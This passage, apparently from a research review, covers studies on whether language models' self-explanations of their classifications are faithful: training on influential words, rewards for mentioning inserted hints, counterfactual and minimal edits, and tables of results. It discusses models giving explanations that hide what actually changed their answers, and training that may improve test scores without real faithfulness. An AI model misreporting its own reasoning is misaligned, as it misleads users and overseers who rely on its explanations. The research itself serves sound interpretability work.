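They made three kinds of training example from these words. In the example sentence, the word list contained only "hate", the redaction blanked out "hate", and the counterfactual replaced it with a word that suited the model's second most likely label, giving "I love waking up early." Doi and colleagues call these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody knows which explanations are truly faithful. They trained each model on 50,000 examples of one kind, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original instruction training to preserve its other skills.

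The table shows the share of one-word explanations that changed the model's answer in a new session, before and after training.

| Task | Model | Word list | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 7B | 12% → 30% | 10% → 27% | 17% → 24% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 13B | 14% → 26% | 11% → 20% | 30% → 60% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 7B | 20% → 46% | 24% → 36% | 8% → 17% |
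| Whether one sentence implies another | 13B | 18% → 30% | 32% → 31% | 24% → 19% |
| Topic of news headlines | 7B | 25% → 20% | 24% → 32% | 9% → 25% |
| Topic of news headlines | 13B | 19% → 28% | 15% → 27% | 5% → 42% |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training the same models on correct labels mostly left the scores unchanged or lowered them, so training on the task alone doesn't explain the gains. On tweets, the 7B model's 30% is close to the 34% for the most influential word before training.

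The models trained on single words also gave better lists when the prompt allowed any number of words. On tweets, the share of lists that passed rose from 22% to 45% for the 7B model and from 23% to 44% for the 13B model. Longer lists don't explain this, because the trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of the same length. Redactions and counterfactuals did not improve as consistently.

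Word lists also transferred best to new tasks. After the 13B model was trained on tweets, its lists passed 7 percentage points more often on sentence pairs and 4 points more often on news, although its training included no explanations for either task. Training on one format helped with the others, so a model trained to list influential words became better at redacting or replacing them. Some of these comparisons between formats use fewer than 50 usable explanations.

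### Rewarding explanations that mention what changed the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, apply a similar idea to free-text explanations. They insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model is asked whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. If the model chooses "helpful" but switches to "take credit" when the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it receives a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions "secretly" and 0 if it doesn't. If the insertion doesn't change the answer, the model receives the reward for not mentioning it.

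The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If half the insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 80% of those and 20% of the rest, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero.

For inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention an irrelevant word, but they may also give the reader less useful context. Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models were copying long stretches of the question to make sure they included the right word.

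In another experiment, they trained the models only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55 for inserted words, but their explanations still rarely mentioned those words.

The results for hints, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", are harder to interpret because the paper gives the same scores for both kinds of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, and one pair may be a copying error. There was little transfer between inserted words and hints. Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints after training on inserted words, but Qwen did not show this effect, and training on hints did not help either model with inserted words.

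*Did the Model Use That?*, from October 2026, trains only the last line of a response, where the model states which supplied information its answer relied on. To choose the target for that line, the researchers remove a piece of information, such as the user's suggestion, and run the question four times. If the suggested answer appears at most once, the target credits the suggestion. If it appears at least three times, the target is "none", because the model would probably have given that answer anyway.

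This raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and uninfluential information, from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing scores 0.50. A version trained on the same statements shuffled among the examples stayed at chance, so the gain must come from the information in the labels and not from learning the format. A version trained with Cheah and colleagues' reward also stayed at chance, but that training left out parts of their method, so it isn't a fair replication.

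Even the successful version was wrong about one time in six, mostly because it failed to distinguish information that had changed its answer from information that only agreed with it. The training also had to cover several sources of information, because models trained only on users' suggestions became less accurate about other sources, such as retrieved passages.

### More faithful, or only better at the test?

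Doi and colleagues considered whether their models had merely learned tricks suited to the test. The words in the explanations that passed changed with the task. After training on tweets, the 13B model often named "not", "can't" and "hate" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. It had therefore not memorized one list, but it could have learned to name the word most typical of a label, which requires no information about how it classified the text.

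The negations suggest that the model also learned which words can change a label. In "I'm not happy", redacting "happy" leaves "I'm not [REDACTED]", which still sounds negative, while redacting "not" may make the sentence sound positive. Naming "not" is therefore more likely to pass the test. This applies to most competent sentiment classifiers, so a model could learn it without learning anything specific to itself.

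Doi and colleagues' experiment has no control to show whether training taught the model about itself or about words in general. Researchers could test this by training one model on the words that influenced another. If it then explained its own labels as well as a model trained on its own influential words, the training would have taught it about words in general. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for hints in multiple-choice questions, and Qwen's advantage in explaining itself suggests that general knowledge isn't always enough.

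Training also changed the classifiers whose labels the models were explaining. After training on word lists, accuracy on news headlines fell from 75% to 53% for the 7B model and from 82% to 60% for the 13B model. Doi and colleagues don't regard the losses as significant, but a less certain classifier may change its answer more easily whichever word is removed. Redacting random words before and after training would show how much of the gain in faithfulness comes from this effect. The improvement on tweets is more convincing because accuracy on them rose by about seven points.

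Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They used the original model to label which insertions mattered and did not update the labels as training changed the model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the trained model's answers moving closer to the old labels rather than from better explanations.

To avoid changing the model being explained, Li and colleagues leave the original alone and train a copy. The copy learns to predict whether removing part of the input would change the original's answer, and what the new answer would be. They concede that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, since training makes the copy a different model. That hardly matters to someone looking for faults in a film-review classifier, because the classifier keeps its accuracy and a researcher can check the copy's predictions by running the original.

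Doi and colleagues did not try a harder test, using an unusual fault that was absent from the explanation training. For example, a model could be trained to explain its labels for ordinary reviews, then learn to rely on an actor's name. If it cited "Morgan Freeman" as the reason for a positive label, the explanation training would have taught it something more general than which words usually decide sentiment.

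### Training on human rationales

Resck and colleagues wanted more plausible highlights, and they changed the classifier to get them. They used small BERT-like models and a simpler classifier based on word frequencies. Training minimized a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × classification error + w₂ × rationale error

The weights add up to 1. The rationale error is low when the classifier gives the correct label a higher score on the human rationale alone than on random words from the same text. For the invented review "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden, but the music is lovely", the classifier should score "negative" higher when given only "dull" and "wooden" than when given only "plot" and "music".

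The researchers trained several classifiers with different weights, then used LIME to rank the words behind their predictions. They measured how well these rankings agreed with human rationales, on a scale where 100 means every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. The table shows the changes in points compared with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
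|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| Hate speech | Word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Sentiment of tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |

Agreement rose in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and accuracy fell in four. The largest gain in agreement came with a large loss of accuracy, but most of the changes were small. Resck and colleagues chose the classifiers for this comparison by looking at plots of the test results, so the smallest improvements may come more from that choice than from the method.

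The effect on faithfulness was mixed. Sufficiency improved in most cases, by as much as 0.40, while comprehensiveness usually fell slightly. The gain in sufficiency is to be expected, because the training gave the classifiers practice with rationales on their own, and it may mean only that they now handle fragments better. Compared with a classifier trained on hate-speech rationales in another way, Resck and colleagues' classifier agreed slightly better with people (73.0 versus 72.0), but its highlights had lower comprehensiveness (0.40 versus 0.53).

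Resck and colleagues also respond to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that pursuing plausibility can produce explanations that persuade without being faithful. They argue that their method is different because it changes the classifier's reasoning, which LIME then explains, rather than training LIME to give plausible explanations. This is a good reply if the classifier's reasoning really does change. But the classifier may still use other words when given the full text, even if it has learned to classify correctly from the rationale alone.

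The objection is stronger if developers train a language model to name the words that people marked. As in the review about Iran, this may change only the highlighted words and leave the classifier's real reason hidden. Overlap with human rationales would then rise without any gain in faithfulness.

### Asking for an edit instead of a highlight

A counterfactual self-explanation is easier for a user to check than a highlight. The user can paste the edited review into a new chat, and the edit is valid if the model gives the review a different label. The edited review is a complete text, whereas deleting highlighted words leaves gaps.

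Randl and colleagues (2024) found that 94% of Llama 3-8B's edits to film-review excerpts were valid, as were 95% of Gemma-7B's and 39% of Gemma-2B's. Far fewer edits to food recalls were valid, and the Gemma models sometimes put asterisks around "salmonella" instead of replacing it. Randl and colleagues suggest telling the model which label the edited text should receive, which would at least make the task clearer.

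In 2025, Randl and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, which is to generate several edits and keep one that changes the model's label. They raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied, and run each edit through the model to check the label. They also give a formula for estimating how many attempts this will take. In their experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, but unlike SHAP, it doesn't score every word.

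A simple calculation shows why a few attempts can be enough. If each has an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Llama 3 produced a valid edit on the food recalls with probability p = 0.29, so nine attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The number of attempts needed will vary between texts, and a model that keeps replacing "salmonella" with other bacteria could need many more.

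Resampling makes the explanation more useful but provides weaker evidence of whether the model can identify the reasons for its own predictions. A model could propose edits almost at random and still end up with a valid one, because the repeated checks reject the failures. As with occlusion, the evidence comes from running the classifier on altered texts.

### Valid edits are often too large

An edit can change the label without showing how close the original input was to getting a different one. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and its explanation is that it would have predicted no disease at 110. Even if this is true, the explanation gives a poor idea of the model's threshold if lowering the pressure to 132 would have been enough. The smallest edit that changes the label would be more informative.

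In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the smallest edit that would change their own prediction. They used profiles with two to four features instead of ordinary texts so that they could ask a model about every possible profile, such as all 1,920 combinations of age and education for income. This let them compare the model's edit with the closest profile that received a different prediction.

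The seven models included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, 97% of the edits to income profiles were valid on average. When they asked for the smallest possible change, 36% were. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest valid edit in 3% of cases with the first request and 15% with the second.

When o3 wasn't asked for a small change, its edits were always valid but often extreme. When it had to change a house's features so that the predicted price rose above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When it tried to make the smallest change, only around 40% of its edits were valid, though those were close to the minimum.

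Mayne and colleagues think these failures arise mainly because models have difficulty predicting their own answers. They read 30 samples of reasoning by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and found that it did not try to predict its own answers and often wrote as if the classifier were another model. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid edits only from 21% to 23%. Weak arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failures, since o3 could always identify the closest of four profiles. Unstable predictions don't explain them either, since 91% of Llama 3.3-70B's failed edits on the income task also failed under every one of 50 rewordings of the question.

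These percentages don't apply to film reviews, where nobody can list every possible edit, but the same problem can arise. Replacing a whole negative review with "I loved it" would almost certainly change the label but explain nothing about the original.

### Larger models make more edits that work

Kalyvas and colleagues compared the edits with human rationales and also measured how often the edits changed the model's own label. They reduced e-SNLI to the yes-or-no question of whether one text implies another. The table shows the share of edits that changed the label, averaged over the three versions of the request.

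| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3 | 20% | 89% |
| e-SNLI | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Model size mattered more than the wording of the request. Each doubling in size went with an average rise of 12 percentage points, but the gains did not continue at that rate. Llama's edits to film reviews worked 96.5% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 96.0% at 70 billion when the request for an edit continued the original chat.

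The smallest models may also have been poor classifiers. With the plain request, Llama 3.2-1B edited about half of each film review, but its own label changed in only 3% of cases. It may have given nearly every review the same label, in which case even a good edit would have failed to change it.

Asking for the key words first moved more of the edits inside human rationales, but the evidence that it made the edits less faithful is weaker than Kalyvas and colleagues suggest. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and task, 63% of edits changed the model's label when it listed the words first, compared with 62% for the plain request and 65% when the chat continued. Listing the words first lowered the success rate of the three largest Qwen models on both tasks but raised it for several smaller ones. Getting a model to edit the words people consider important therefore doesn't reliably produce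 edits that change its label.

Most of the edits stayed close to the original text, but Kalyvas and colleagues could not check whether they were the smallest that would work. Counting changed words also measures the size of an edit imperfectly. Replacing "dull" with "breathtaking" changes one word, but the milder "watchable" might have been enough.

### What a valid edit reveals

A valid edit shows that, for this text, all the changes together are enough to change the model's label, but it doesn't show which of them were necessary. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts, the original review calls a film "dull, predictable" and says it "failed to engage the audience". The edited version calls it "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which changes the label from negative to positive. All three criticisms might have mattered, or one might have been enough for the negative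 label. A user could test this by restoring the original phrases one at a time and running the model on each version.

A valid edit also doesn't prove that the replaced words caused the original label. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" may change the label because the new word has a strong effect, even if the old one had little influence. Masking "dull" tests its influence more directly. The edit tests how the model responds to the opposite evidence, so the two checks can disagree without either being wrong.

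A model can also write a valid edit without access to the reasons for its own prediction. Kalyvas and colleagues prompt the model for changes that would alter the prediction of "the classifier", without telling it that it is the classifier. General knowledge of how people praise and criticize films is usually enough to write such an edit. Randl and colleagues likewise say that valid edits don't necessarily explain a model's internal processes, though they can show whether it has understood the task.

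A failed edit may be more informative to a user than a valid one. Suppose the classifier labels the Morgan Freeman review "positive" because of the actor's name, and the model changes "Excitedly" to "Reluctantly" to try to make the label negative. If the label stays "positive", the user learns that something else in the review supports it. If the model had only highlighted "Excitedly", the user wouldn't have learned this unless somebody tested the highlight.
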